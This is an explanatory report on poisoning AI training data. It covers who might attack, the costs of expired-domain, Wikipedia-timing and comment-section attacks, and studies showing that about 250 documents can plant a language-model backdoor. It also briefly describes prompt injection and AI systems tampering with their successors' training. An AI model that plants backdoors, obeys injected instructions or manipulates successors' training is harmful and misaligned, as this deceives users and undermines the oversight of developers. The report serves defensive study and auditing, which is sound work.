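# Data poisoning by hostile actors and third-party audits of AI training data

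## What data poisoning is and who might do it

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing an AI system's training data to make the system fail, mislead its users or respond to a hidden signal. The idea is older than chatbots, but it has become a more pressing worry with large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because developers train them on trillions of words from sources they neither own nor read in full. One proposed remedy is to have outsiders audit training datasets, much as accountants audit a company's books. Whether such an audit could catch a poisoner depends on where the poisoned data enters the training process, what the poisoner wants to achieve and how much the poisoner can spend.

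### How a language model gets its data

A language model is a program that predicts the next stretch of text from the text before it. Its developer trains it in stages, and different people supply the data for each.

The raw material comes mostly from the web. Programs called crawlers collect it by following links and saving a copy of each page they find. Some developers run their own crawlers, and many use free archives from Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation. Its announcement *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages, which its crawler saved in two weeks from 40.2 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). The owner of each site decides what the crawler finds there, and anyone with permission to post on the site can do the same on a smaller scale.

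Software then extracts the text, discarding menus, buttons and page layout. Data filters, which are automatic rules or classifiers that remove unwanted items, discard much of what remains. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) followed web text through one publicly documented set of filters. Simple rules removed pages that were too short, too repetitive or from blocked addresses, a language check kept the English ones, and a classifier scored their quality. An attacker on the open web can put text online but does not directly control whether it reaches the training data. Site owners decide who may post, the operators of the crawl decide what to save, and the model's developer decides what to keep.

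The text that survives is the corpus, which the model learns from in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers measure a corpus in tokens, the units of text that a model reads, each about three quarters of an English word. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion adjustable parameters needs about 11 trillion tokens, or some 8 trillion words. It adds that few developers publish the details of their sources, so outside attackers and inspectors both have to guess what those sources are.

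Some developers add another training stage with better text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an unusually open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion selected tokens. More than a fifth of those tokens came from ordinary web pages, so an outsider's text can still get in, and each page has more influence in a pool that small.

The last stage, fine-tuning, trains the model on smaller, chosen datasets that shape how it answers, such as examples of good replies and ratings in which people compare two replies and mark the better one. Researchers disagree about who could poison this data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) treats everything after pretraining as closed to ordinary web users. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from secret tampering, likewise think an attacker would generally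 need an insider, since most of this data is private. But *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, notes that organisations typically rely on crowd workers and open-source contributors for example replies, which they find hard to vet.

These accounts are consistent if data suppliers are counted among the possible attackers. A stranger cannot edit a developer's private dataset, but a contractor paid to write or rate replies can add to it, and a volunteer can add to a public dataset that the developer later downloads. For this reason, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), writing for Microsoft's security teams in *Trained to betray*, treat poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of trained models as supply chain attacks. The public also has a limited way to interfere. Banerjee and Aarne note that if a developer trains on users' ratings of a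 chatbot's answers, a coordinated group of users could influence the training without breaking into anything.

An outsider can poison mainly the data crawled from the web. A supplier can poison whatever data it sells, gives away or labels. An insider can tamper with every stage, including the filters, and can learn what the filters catch before writing any poisoned data.

### Degrading, biasing and backdooring a model

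Data poisoning "alters data or feedback so that the model learns attacker-preferred behavior" (*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Attackers may want a model to learn different behaviors, as three hypothetical cases show.

Degradation attacks make a model worse for everybody who uses it. For example, someone who dislikes AI coding tools could fill hobby programming sites with snippets that look sound but contain small mistakes, and a model that learned from enough of them would write worse programs. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as an "availability" attack because users lose a working service, while Banerjee and Aarne call it sabotage.

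Suppose a mattress company floods the web with posts in which people with bad backs praise its product. A model trained on these posts is no less capable, but it recommends that brand whenever someone asks about back pain. The closest category in the NIST taxonomy for this single-subject bias is "targeted" poisoning, which changes the output for a small set of inputs and does not affect the rest.

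The last case is a backdoor, a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular signal is present. For example, a bank's assistant might summarise loan applications accurately for months, until one contains the words "harbour bluebell". It then describes the applicant as low-risk, whatever the figures show. The word, phrase or situation that activates a backdoor, here "harbour bluebell", is called the trigger.

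The three differ most in how easily testing reveals them. Degradation lowers ordinary performance scores, so a developer usually notices it, though perhaps only after paying for the training run. Banerjee and Aarne, using the example of political slant, say a general bias is also fairly easy to find, because testers need only ask the model many questions on the subject. That works only if they think of the subject, and a developer who checks for political slant may never check for bias on other subjects, such as mattresses. A backdoor is harder still to find, because the model seems normal to a tester who does not know the trigger. This is much of the case for examining the data as well as the model, since the trigger for many backdoors is somewhere in the training text.

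Banerjee and Aarne also describe a more distant possibility, a model with a "secret loyalty". It would advance the attacker's interests in many kinds of situations, deciding when to act without needing a trigger. They thought the models of the time were incapable of this, and they doubt that text scattered across the web could instil anything so precise.

Researchers measure the amount of poison either by the poison rate, which is the share of the training data that is poisoned, or by the number of poisoned documents. The two are easy to mix up. Graf and colleagues, for example, measured the rate in tokens and tested rates from 0.1% down to 0.001%, or one token in 100,000. A thousand poisoned pages of a thousand tokens each make up one millionth of a trillion-token corpus, but only one ten-millionth of a corpus ten times larger. A larger corpus therefore protects the model if an attack needs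 a certain rate, but only makes the poison harder to find if the attack needs a certain number of documents. Experiments suggest that at least one simple kind of backdoor needs a certain number, about 250.

Research on data poisoning predates language models. The NIST taxonomy traces it to attacks in 2006 on programs that learned to recognise computer worms, and in 2008 on spam filters. The first backdoor poisoning attack followed in 2017. Researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels on those images, and the image classifier learned to give the new label to anything with the patch on it. In 2021 Andrew Lohn's brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University extended the concern from single experiments to common practice across the field. Developers saved time and money by using shared tools, models and datasets, and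 an attacker who quietly altered a small part of a popular dataset could affect every system built on it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government programme on hidden backdoors, repeats the warning for data scraped from the web, which comes from even more scattered sources.

### What poisoning is not

Training data is full of errors that nobody planted, such as outdated facts, duplicates, bad translations and the prejudices of whoever wrote the page. These can harm a model as much as an attack can, and the symptoms may look the same. The NIST taxonomy nonetheless leaves out accidental flaws. The distinction matters in practice because an attacker can download the publicly released filtering tools, as Graf and colleagues assume in their study, and keep rewriting the text until it passes. A check that catches accidental errors well may therefore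 work badly against deliberate poisoning.

Prompt injection is an attack on a model already in use. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and can mistake one for the other. If an assistant that sorts email opens a message containing the line "forward this inbox to the following address", it may forward the inbox. The attack does not change the model, so once the message is deleted, it cannot affect how the assistant handles later emails.

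Retrieval manipulation causes the most confusion. Many chatbots search the web and base their answers on the pages they find, so somebody who wants a chatbot to repeat a claim can publish pages for it to find, without influencing its training. On 20 October 2026, a video, probably AI-generated, appeared online with a false accusation of misconduct against a Texas Senate candidate. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2 November) reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the falsehood. Retrieval is a much more likely route than training, because thirteen days is very little time for a claim to be crawled, filtered, used in a training run and released in a product.

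The same mechanism works on subjects that the mainstream press ignores. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such subjects. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven in ten of the 128 answers GDI counted. GDI's explanation is that the models searched and found little besides Kremlin-aligned pages.

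Self-described poisoners also blur the distinction between corrupting a model's training data and corrupting the material it looks up. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) credits one online group with getting DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. But a search summary draws on search results, so the episode is not evidence that any model had changed. Researchers use the word "poisoning" broadly too. Vassilev and colleagues write of "knowledge base poisoning" when an attacker corrupts the documents that a chatbot consults, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* also counts this as poisoning.

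The narrower sense of data poisoning is the useful one for anyone deciding whether to audit training data, because only poisoning of the training data changes the model itself. The model keeps the poisoned behaviour, with or without a search engine, until the developer retrains or repairs it, whereas a retrieved falsehood goes away when the page is removed or the chatbot's operator blocks the site. Even a complete audit of the training data would not find a page that a chatbot will retrieve later.

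A campaign can still aim both to influence chatbots' training and to reach people through search, because one page can do both. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a network of fake local news sites across 14 US states. The researchers who found the network believe its makers want to train chatbots to favour certain candidates. The sites might eventually do that, but they can reach voters much sooner by turning up in a search.

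### Who might do it

Security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can reach. It should also include cost, since more people can afford a cheap attack than an expensive one. The NIST taxonomy classifies attackers by knowledge, from "white-box" attackers, who know everything about the system, to "black-box" attackers, who know little or nothing beyond what any user can see. The attacker that Graf and colleagues describe is close to the black-box end, because they can't see the developer's data or code and don't know which pages the crawler will visit.

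Banerjee and Aarne name four likely attackers: states, insiders, terrorist organisations, and AI systems that have developed their own aims and might tamper with the training of their successors. They set aside financially motivated groups. The table below adds activists and commercial manipulators and leaves out AI systems, which Banerjee and Aarne say would have much the same access as insiders.

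| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge | Access | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Sabotage, intelligence, military or political advantage | Very high; can steal internal details | The web, suppliers, break-ins, recruited staff | Large |
| Insiders | Ideology, grievance, personal power, orders from a foreign service | First-hand, filters included | Training data and systems directly | One person's time and skill |
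| Activists | Damage to AI models | Mostly public documents | Their own websites and public forums | Volunteers' time |
| Commercial manipulators | Sales, or a way past a filter | Public documents and trials on the finished product | The web; perhaps suppliers | Whatever the return justifies |
| Terrorist groups | Propaganda, damage to military systems | Limited to moderate | Public data | Small |

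Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, and their reasoning is sound, though limited. States have sabotaged industrial and nuclear equipment before, and they can combine methods, for instance by stealing the details of a company's filters and then writing web text that passes them. The possible reward is also growing. In the scenario that opens *AI Integrity*, Chinese intelligence officers poison one coding assistant, and because American firms let it write nearly all their new software, the flaws spread through the whole economy. The risk that the victim will identify them restrains states, but poisoning the public web may weaken that restraint, since anyone could have posted the text.

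The paper treats insiders as a somewhat smaller threat because prosecution deters them, but it makes an exception for top executives. A chief executive can often override security controls, explain away unusual access as a business need and put pressure on internal reviewers. No company can fully guard against that with its own staff, which is a better argument for outside scrutiny than any based on poisoned web pages.

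The evidence on terrorist groups is thin. Banerjee and Aarne rate an attempt as moderately likely and success as less likely, since such groups could manage only crude poisoning of public data, but they cite no case. They don't discuss activists, some of whom are known to be trying. One project, Poison Fountain, offers website owners corrupted text to feed to crawlers. Its founders declared that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", as Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. By one account its members work for large AI companies, so some activists may also be insiders.

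Banerjee and Aarne's list is weakest on financial motives. They argue that poisoning a model pays poorly compared with ransomware or data theft and takes more skill. In a footnote, they consider a trader who biases the models that investment firms consult to favour certain shares, and buys those shares beforehand. They doubt the scheme would work because the trader could not predict how far the models would move the market or when, and because regulators watch for unusual trades.

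That argument is persuasive for share prices but much less so for spam and advertising. The few real poisoning attacks in the NIST taxonomy include large-scale efforts around 2016 to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, in which attackers sent millions of emails so that later malicious ones would get through. In another, someone submitted doctored samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious software, and caused it to misclassify that family. People who make a living from spam and ransomware had obvious reasons to carry out these attacks. A company that wants a chatbot to recommend its mattresses doesn't need to time anything either. It already pays for online promotion, and it would benefit from any lasting bias in its favour.

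Graf and colleagues tested something close to this. They pretrained small models, of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text with a small amount of added text that favoured one firm in a pair, such as Citroën and Renault or Boeing and Airbus. The models assigned higher probability to statements favouring that firm than to the same statements with the names swapped. Fine-tuning on clean data then removed much of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and one with 709 million parameters kept under 15%. Commercial models are far larger than these, so an advertiser might get little for the money.

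Poisoning web text also gives an attacker slower feedback than the Gmail case did. Google updated its spam filter continually, so a spammer soon learned whether a trick had worked. Someone who poisons web text may wait months for a new model and never find out whether the text was in its training data. Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning attacks in general are difficult to mount in the real world. Banerjee and Aarne seem right that professional criminals have better options, but wrong to treat all profit-seekers as professional criminals. Marketers also seek profit, and they are numerous, face little legal risk, and are used to spending money on methods that may not work.

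An inspection of training data would therefore have to account for actors as different as an intelligence service, a mattress company and sometimes the developer's own management. Banerjee and Aarne use "data auditing" to mean filters that catch poison together with records of provenance, which show where each piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. A developer can do all of this alone. In a third-party audit, someone independent of the organisation examines it against stated criteria. For training data, an outsider would check the dataset and its records, then tell people who cannot look for themselves what the check found and how far they can rely on it.

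## Getting poison into web data: expired domains, Wikipedia and comment sections

An outsider who wants to poison a model first has to get text or images into its training data. Researchers long assumed that the attacker could already change the dataset, and studied how much damage the poison did and how to find it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether somebody with little money and no inside help could reach a real dataset. They found two ways, one for collections of images and one for Wikipedia. Three years later Graf and colleagues looked at a much larger target, the comment sections of ordinary websites.

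### Buying the addresses in an image dataset

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses rather than collections of images. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses, each with a caption for the picture at that address. The pictures would take up several hundred terabytes, and distributing copies would raise privacy and copyright problems, so the maintainers of such lists leave the downloading to each user. Someone who downloads the pictures two years later gets whatever is at those addresses by then, even if the maintainers checked every picture when they made the list. Carlini and colleagues call an attack on this weakness "split-view poisoning", because the maintainer and the user see different things at the same address.

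An attacker can change a website's pictures without breaking into it. Website owners rent their domains, the names in web addresses such as example.org, and lose them if they stop paying. Anyone can then register the domain and serve new pictures at the old addresses. The captions do not change, because they are part of the published list.

The team counted the expired domains in ten datasets and looked up the cost of registering them. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 40,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000), two large lists of captioned images. Older lists were easier targets because more of their domains had expired, but new ones were vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out in August 2022, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, and some of the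 domains had expired in that time.

An attacker who buys an expired domain can poison only the copies of a dataset that are downloaded afterward. To find out whether people were still downloading the datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each one and logged the requests, answering each with an error message instead of an image. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

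The researchers tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each picture they wanted a model to misread, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The resulting image-recognition model gave 60% of the target pictures the wrong label they had chosen. In a second test, they got the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to flag 90% of the harmless target pictures as indecent. Each test had only ten target pictures, so the percentages are rough. The 1,000 images replaced for each target were about one fortieth of what $60 could buy, although an attacker might have to pay more for images with suitable captions.

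To check whether anyone had already done this, the researchers looked for domains that had changed hands and whose pictures had also changed. In one dataset of 3.3 million images they found a single match, a domain whose new owner was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but that is weaker evidence because about 183 million of its images had changed in some way between the dataset's release and August 2022, and the team could look closely at only a few thousand of the domains involved. Ordinary changes are so common that a malicious one would be hard to spot.

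### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Wikipedia is vulnerable because AI developers train on periodic snapshots of it rather than on the live site. Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site and instead publishes these complete copies, which came out twice a month at the time of the study. Anyone can edit an article, and volunteers undo most vandalism quickly. But if a snapshot is taken while the vandalism is up, everyone who trains on that snapshot gets the vandalised version, even if a volunteer corrects the live article five minutes later.

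A malicious edit made at a random time would usually miss the snapshot. But the snapshot software went through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a particular article. They also found from 18 months of edit records that about a third of corrections came more than an hour after the edit. From these findings, they estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to English Wikipedia would end up in the snapshot.

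This figure is better read as the success rate of a single malicious edit. An attacker who targets one article has about a 1 in 15 chance with each attempt and can try again at the next snapshot. The researchers present the figure as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, which makes the threat sound worse than it is. That reading assumes one malicious edit to every article, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia would block the attacker long before the edits were finished. For ethical reasons, the researchers made no edits themselves, so they calculated even the success rate from past records.

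Smaller Wikipedias were often more exposed. Of the 35 other languages the team analysed, 22 were easier to poison than English, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. Snapshots of the smaller Wikipedias took less time to make and were easier to predict. Multilingual models also tend to rely on Wikipedia more than English-only models do.

### Hashes, shuffled snapshots and who adopted them

Both attacks have fairly simple defences. For image lists, Carlini and colleagues proposed cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and even a slight change to the file produces a different string. If the maintainers publish each picture's hash along with its address, the user's software can recompute the hash after downloading and discard any picture that doesn't match. This prevents an attacker who later buys the domain from substituting a new picture.

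Checking for exact hashes also excludes pictures that honest websites have changed, for example by resizing or compressing them. The researchers had original copies of the 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who required exact matches would have lost two thirds of the dataset. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more of it, but an attacker can fool them.

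This explains why the adoption of hashes has been patchy. Before the study, only two of the ten datasets came with hashes, both small collections of faces, and most of the popular download programs for those two ignored them. After the researchers warned the maintainers, six more datasets published hashes. The researchers also added an optional check to the download program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But the makers of LAION-400M left the use of hashes optional because, as Carlini and colleagues put it, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". None of the three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had hashes.

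The conference reviewers who accepted the paper complained that the attack worked only where standard integrity checks were missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked them. Both are right, but the reply matters more to anyone planning an audit. Integrity checks have existed for decades, but they protect nobody if dataset makers leave them out and users switch them off. An outsider could test for both quite easily.

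For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying the articles in random order over a full day. They estimated this would protect about 90% of articles from an attacker who made one badly timed edit and didn't come back. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. About half of recorded corrections came within five minutes of the edit, and about 90% within a day. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

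A matching hash shows only that a picture is the same one the maintainers recorded. If the picture was already poisoned then, the hash will still match, so hashes can be only one part of a provenance record. Random timing is also limited because it relies on someone eventually noticing the bad edit. A subtle falsehood in an article that few people read might survive either version of the defence.

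### Commenting on other people's websites

Neither defence helps much with the open web. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted original copy of each page and no editors to review changes. Yet Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus for the Olmo 3 models, compared with 0.067% from Wikipedia.

Graf and colleagues therefore asked whether a stranger could get text into the larger part by posting comments. Their attacker owns no websites but uses software to post comments on a great many of them, much as spammers and propaganda networks already do, hoping that some reach a training corpus. The attacker may want to bias a future model or simply degrade it.

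The team split the chance of success into three parts: whether an outsider can comment on a page, whether the comment remains when the page is converted to plain text, and whether the page then passes the developer's filters. They scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive from late 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them. On their own copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers averaging about 38 words. The text-extraction software used for Dolma 3 kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the Dolma 3 filters. For a page picked at random, the chance of getting a comment into the corpus is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

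The table follows a million pages through the same steps.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes simple rules, such as limits on length and repetition | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language check | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

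If 250 poisoned documents are enough for a simple backdoor, as other experiments suggest, the attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is a lot to do by hand but manageable with a program.

The number refers to pages, not comments, and most of the failures are pages where nobody can comment. Software that skipped those pages would have to post only about 6,300 comments to get 250 into the corpus, if every comment were published and stayed up.

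That is a strong assumption, because in a larger count of pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 out of 372,883, or fewer than a quarter, let people post without an account. They also didn't post on live websites, since that could have harmed users, so their estimate leaves out moderators and most spam protection. They did test comments on a private installation of WordPress, the software behind most of the comment sections they found, and the comments appeared in the extracted text as expected. But that installation had default settings and no moderator, so it was easy to attack. The estimate also assumes that the crawler visits the page again after the comment goes up, which the attacker can't control.

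The filters removed planted comments at nearly the same rate as real ones, with 5.5% of the planted comments and 7.2% of the real ones surviving. The filters work on whole pages, so one short comment seldom changes the result. An attacker therefore doesn't need to write especially well, but also can't gain much by writing better. When the researchers had a language model, GPT-4.1, reword comments over several rounds to get past the filters, survival did not significantly improve. Repeated rewriting therefore seems a less serious worry for comments than for whole pages that the attacker controls.

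Advertisements failed completely as a way to poison web data, even though anyone can pay to put text on thousands of other people's pages. When a crawler like Common Crawl's saves a page, the advertising space is usually still empty, because the reader's browser fills it later. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots and found no text advertisements. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but in separate frames that the extraction software cannot read. None of the text that did reach the page itself came from an advertiser, so many people can see an advertisement without its text entering the training data.

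### How far the estimate carries over to other developers

The 0.13% figure applies to one set of tools, and other developers use different ones. In *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026), researchers ran the same web archive through three text extraction programs and then applied the same filters. Of the pages that passed, 61% did so with only one of the three programs. A comment that is left out of one developer's corpus may well end up in another's.

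Poison that activists have put online offers a partial check on the simulation. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked at eight web addresses that Reddit users said served machine-generated text to trap or mislead AI crawlers. Common Crawl's archives for January to June 2026 contained 564 distinct documents of such text from three of the addresses. When the researchers ran this kind of text through several public filtering pipelines, the share that survived varied widely.

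They also searched part of FineWeb, a public training corpus made from Common Crawl. The two crawls they searched had saved 36 pages from one of the addresses, and one of those pages was in FineWeb. That is about 3%, close to the 4% of planted comments that got through both extraction and filtering in Graf and colleagues' simulation, though with a single page the agreement may be luck. The result shows that junk text can get from a live website into a published corpus, but it doesn't measure how hard it is to post on somebody else's site, because the activists ran these sites themselves.

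Graf and colleagues suggest several defences but did not test them. Developers could strip out comments before training, which would prevent most poisoning through comments but also discard a lot of real discussion. They could also compare successive crawls of the same page and treat newly added user text as riskier. Website owners could require accounts or limit how fast people post. Records of where each page came from would be of limited help, because planted comments usually appear on reputable websites. An auditor would need to know which part of the page an outsider wrote, and current pipelines mostly don't record this.

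### What the comments do to a model

Poison in the corpus does harm only if the model learns from it. Graf and colleagues tested this in their experiment with pairs of rival companies, using models of five sizes. Before fine-tuning, unpoisoned models preferred the chosen company 52% to 55% of the time. Poisoning 0.1% of the training tokens raised that to between 71% and 74% at every size, so the larger models were no more resistant than the small ones.

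The table shows how many percentage points the poison had added before and after fine-tuning on clean data.

| Model size (parameters) | Added by the poison before fine-tuning | Left after fine-tuning | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

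The trend isn't enough to conclude that commercial models would lose all of the bias. The largest model kept more of the bias than the second largest, and at the lowest poison rate it kept about a fifth. The test also used only 20 statements for each pair of companies, so a difference of two or three points is hard to tell from noise. However, these results come from planted text that looked like a transcript of a chatbot conversation, which a developer could easily filter out. When the text looked more like an ordinary comment, the two largest models showed practically no bias after fine-tuning.

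An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), was less reassuring. It supplied the design for the company comparison and reported that poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data can plant harmful behaviours that survive later training. Its attacks also included backdoors. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations may weaken a backdoor less than a bias between two car makers, because the backdoor's trigger never comes up in those conversations, whereas the bias affects how the model talks about cars in general. That would explain why the two results differ, but neither study settles the question.

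How hard it is to bias a commercial model this way depends on whether the share of poison in the training data matters or the total amount. If the share matters, the lowest rate in the experiment would require 110 million poisoned tokens in a corpus of 11 trillion, or about 2.2 million surviving comments. At a success rate of 0.13% per page, the attacker would have to try some 1.6 billion pages, which is nearly as many as Common Crawl saves in a month and more than any company would attempt just to sell more cars.

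If the effect depends on the amount of poison rather than its share of the training data, the attack is far easier. The experiment can't show which matters, because the researchers trained larger models on proportionally more text, and so on proportionally more poison. At the lowest poisoning rate, the bias before fine-tuning grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which had seen 20 times as many poisoned tokens. That would fit an effect that depends on the amount. The largest model's poison at that rate was equivalent to about 10,000 comments.

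Even then, most of the bias would disappear in fine-tuning. On this evidence, flooding comment sections is a poor way to make a chatbot prefer a product. Planting a backdoor seems the more realistic danger, since it may take so few documents, but Graf and colleagues did not train a model with one. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which would make planting a backdoor harder. When the researchers tried this, the trigger for one kind of backdoor survived in only 6.7% of the documents, while the claims about companies survived in about two thirds. To plant that kind of backdoor, an attacker would therefore have to get roughly 15 times as many poisoned pages through.

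Developers working in languages with little text online are probably most at risk. As Graf and colleagues note, the same few thousand comments would make up a much larger share of their data. They also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, and the smaller editions they use were often easier to poison.

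## How many poisoned documents it takes

The estimate that 250 documents are enough for a simple backdoor comes from a joint study by Anthropic (the company that makes Claude), the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers had usually measured poison as a share of the training data, which implied that an attacker needed more of it as corpora grew. In that study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead held the amount of poison fixed and found that the size of the corpus made almost no difference to the attack's success. Later experiments suggest, however, that an attacker may need far more than 250 documents to make a model do something worse than produce gibberish.

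### Seventy-two models and one harmless backdoor

The researchers pretrained models of four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model out of a fixed computing budget. This came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the standard amount of text, to separate the effect of a bigger model from that of a bigger corpus. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times with different random settings, for 72 models in all.

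The poisoned documents trained the models to write gibberish after a particular trigger and normally otherwise. Researchers call this a denial-of-service backdoor, because anyone who can put the trigger in the model's input can make its output useless. The team chose it mainly because they could test for it at any point in pretraining, whereas many more dangerous backdoors show up only after a developer has trained the model to follow instructions.

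The researchers measured success using perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. It is calculated from the probability the model gave each token before producing it. If every token had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model had chosen each token from 20 equally likely candidates. (In symbols, perplexity is exp(−m), where m is the average of ln p over all the tokens and p is each token's probability.) Random text scores higher than sensible text. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the scores. They judged the text noticeably worse if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

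The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

The minimum may be lower than 250, which was the smallest of the three numbers tested that worked. In charts that Anthropic published with the study, the perplexity of the two largest models starts to climb after they have been trained on 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with 100 documents may have fallen only slightly short of the number needed.

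### What a fixed number changes

The table compares the two ways of measuring the attack. Its last column shows how many documents of the same average length would make up 0.1% of the corpus, the share that *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* used in 2024. The bottom row applies the same calculation to the NIST taxonomy's example, which assumes about 21 tokens per parameter instead of 20. Souly and colleagues tested no model near that size.

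| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| 520 billion (not tested) | 11 trillion | 0.000004% | 6.5 million |

Poisoning a leading model takes millions of documents if the attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, but only a few hundred if a fixed number is enough. In the second case, the attack also gets easier as the corpus grows, because a larger corpus takes in more websites where the attacker could place poisoned documents.

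The near-constant number could still be a coincidence. Larger models learn more from each example, but in the main experiment they also had more clean text, and the two effects might have cancelled out. The extra runs make this less likely. When the team kept the model the same and varied the corpus size fourfold, the backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. But they did this only for the 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models, so the effect of corpus size alone is less certain for the larger ones.

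### How far the result reaches

A fixed number of poisoned documents was also enough for a few other behaviours, though the number was not always 250. Souly and colleagues took Pythia, an openly released model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its pretraining with poison that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and the outcome again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. In another test, they trained the model on batches made up entirely of poison, and four were enough whether it had already been trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches. Four batches contain about 4,100 passages, many more than 250, so concentrating the poison seems to be inefficient. The researchers suspect that a model has to be trained on the poison in a number of separate steps.

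They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the attack had a more harmful goal. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse dangerous requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), which covered 161 fine-tuning runs on an AI agent, also found that the attack depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but no backdoor formed with fewer than 750.

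More complicated triggers need more poisoned examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers that work only when several strings appear in the same text. When the trigger required ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. So "near-constant" is best understood as meaning that extra clean data doesn't much raise the number needed for a given trigger and behaviour. The number still varies between backdoors.

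Corpus size is another reason for caution. The corpora in the main experiment ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a factor of 43, and applying the trend to 11 trillion tokens means extrapolating by another factor of 42. The trend could easily continue that far, since nothing in the data suggests that it is about to stop.

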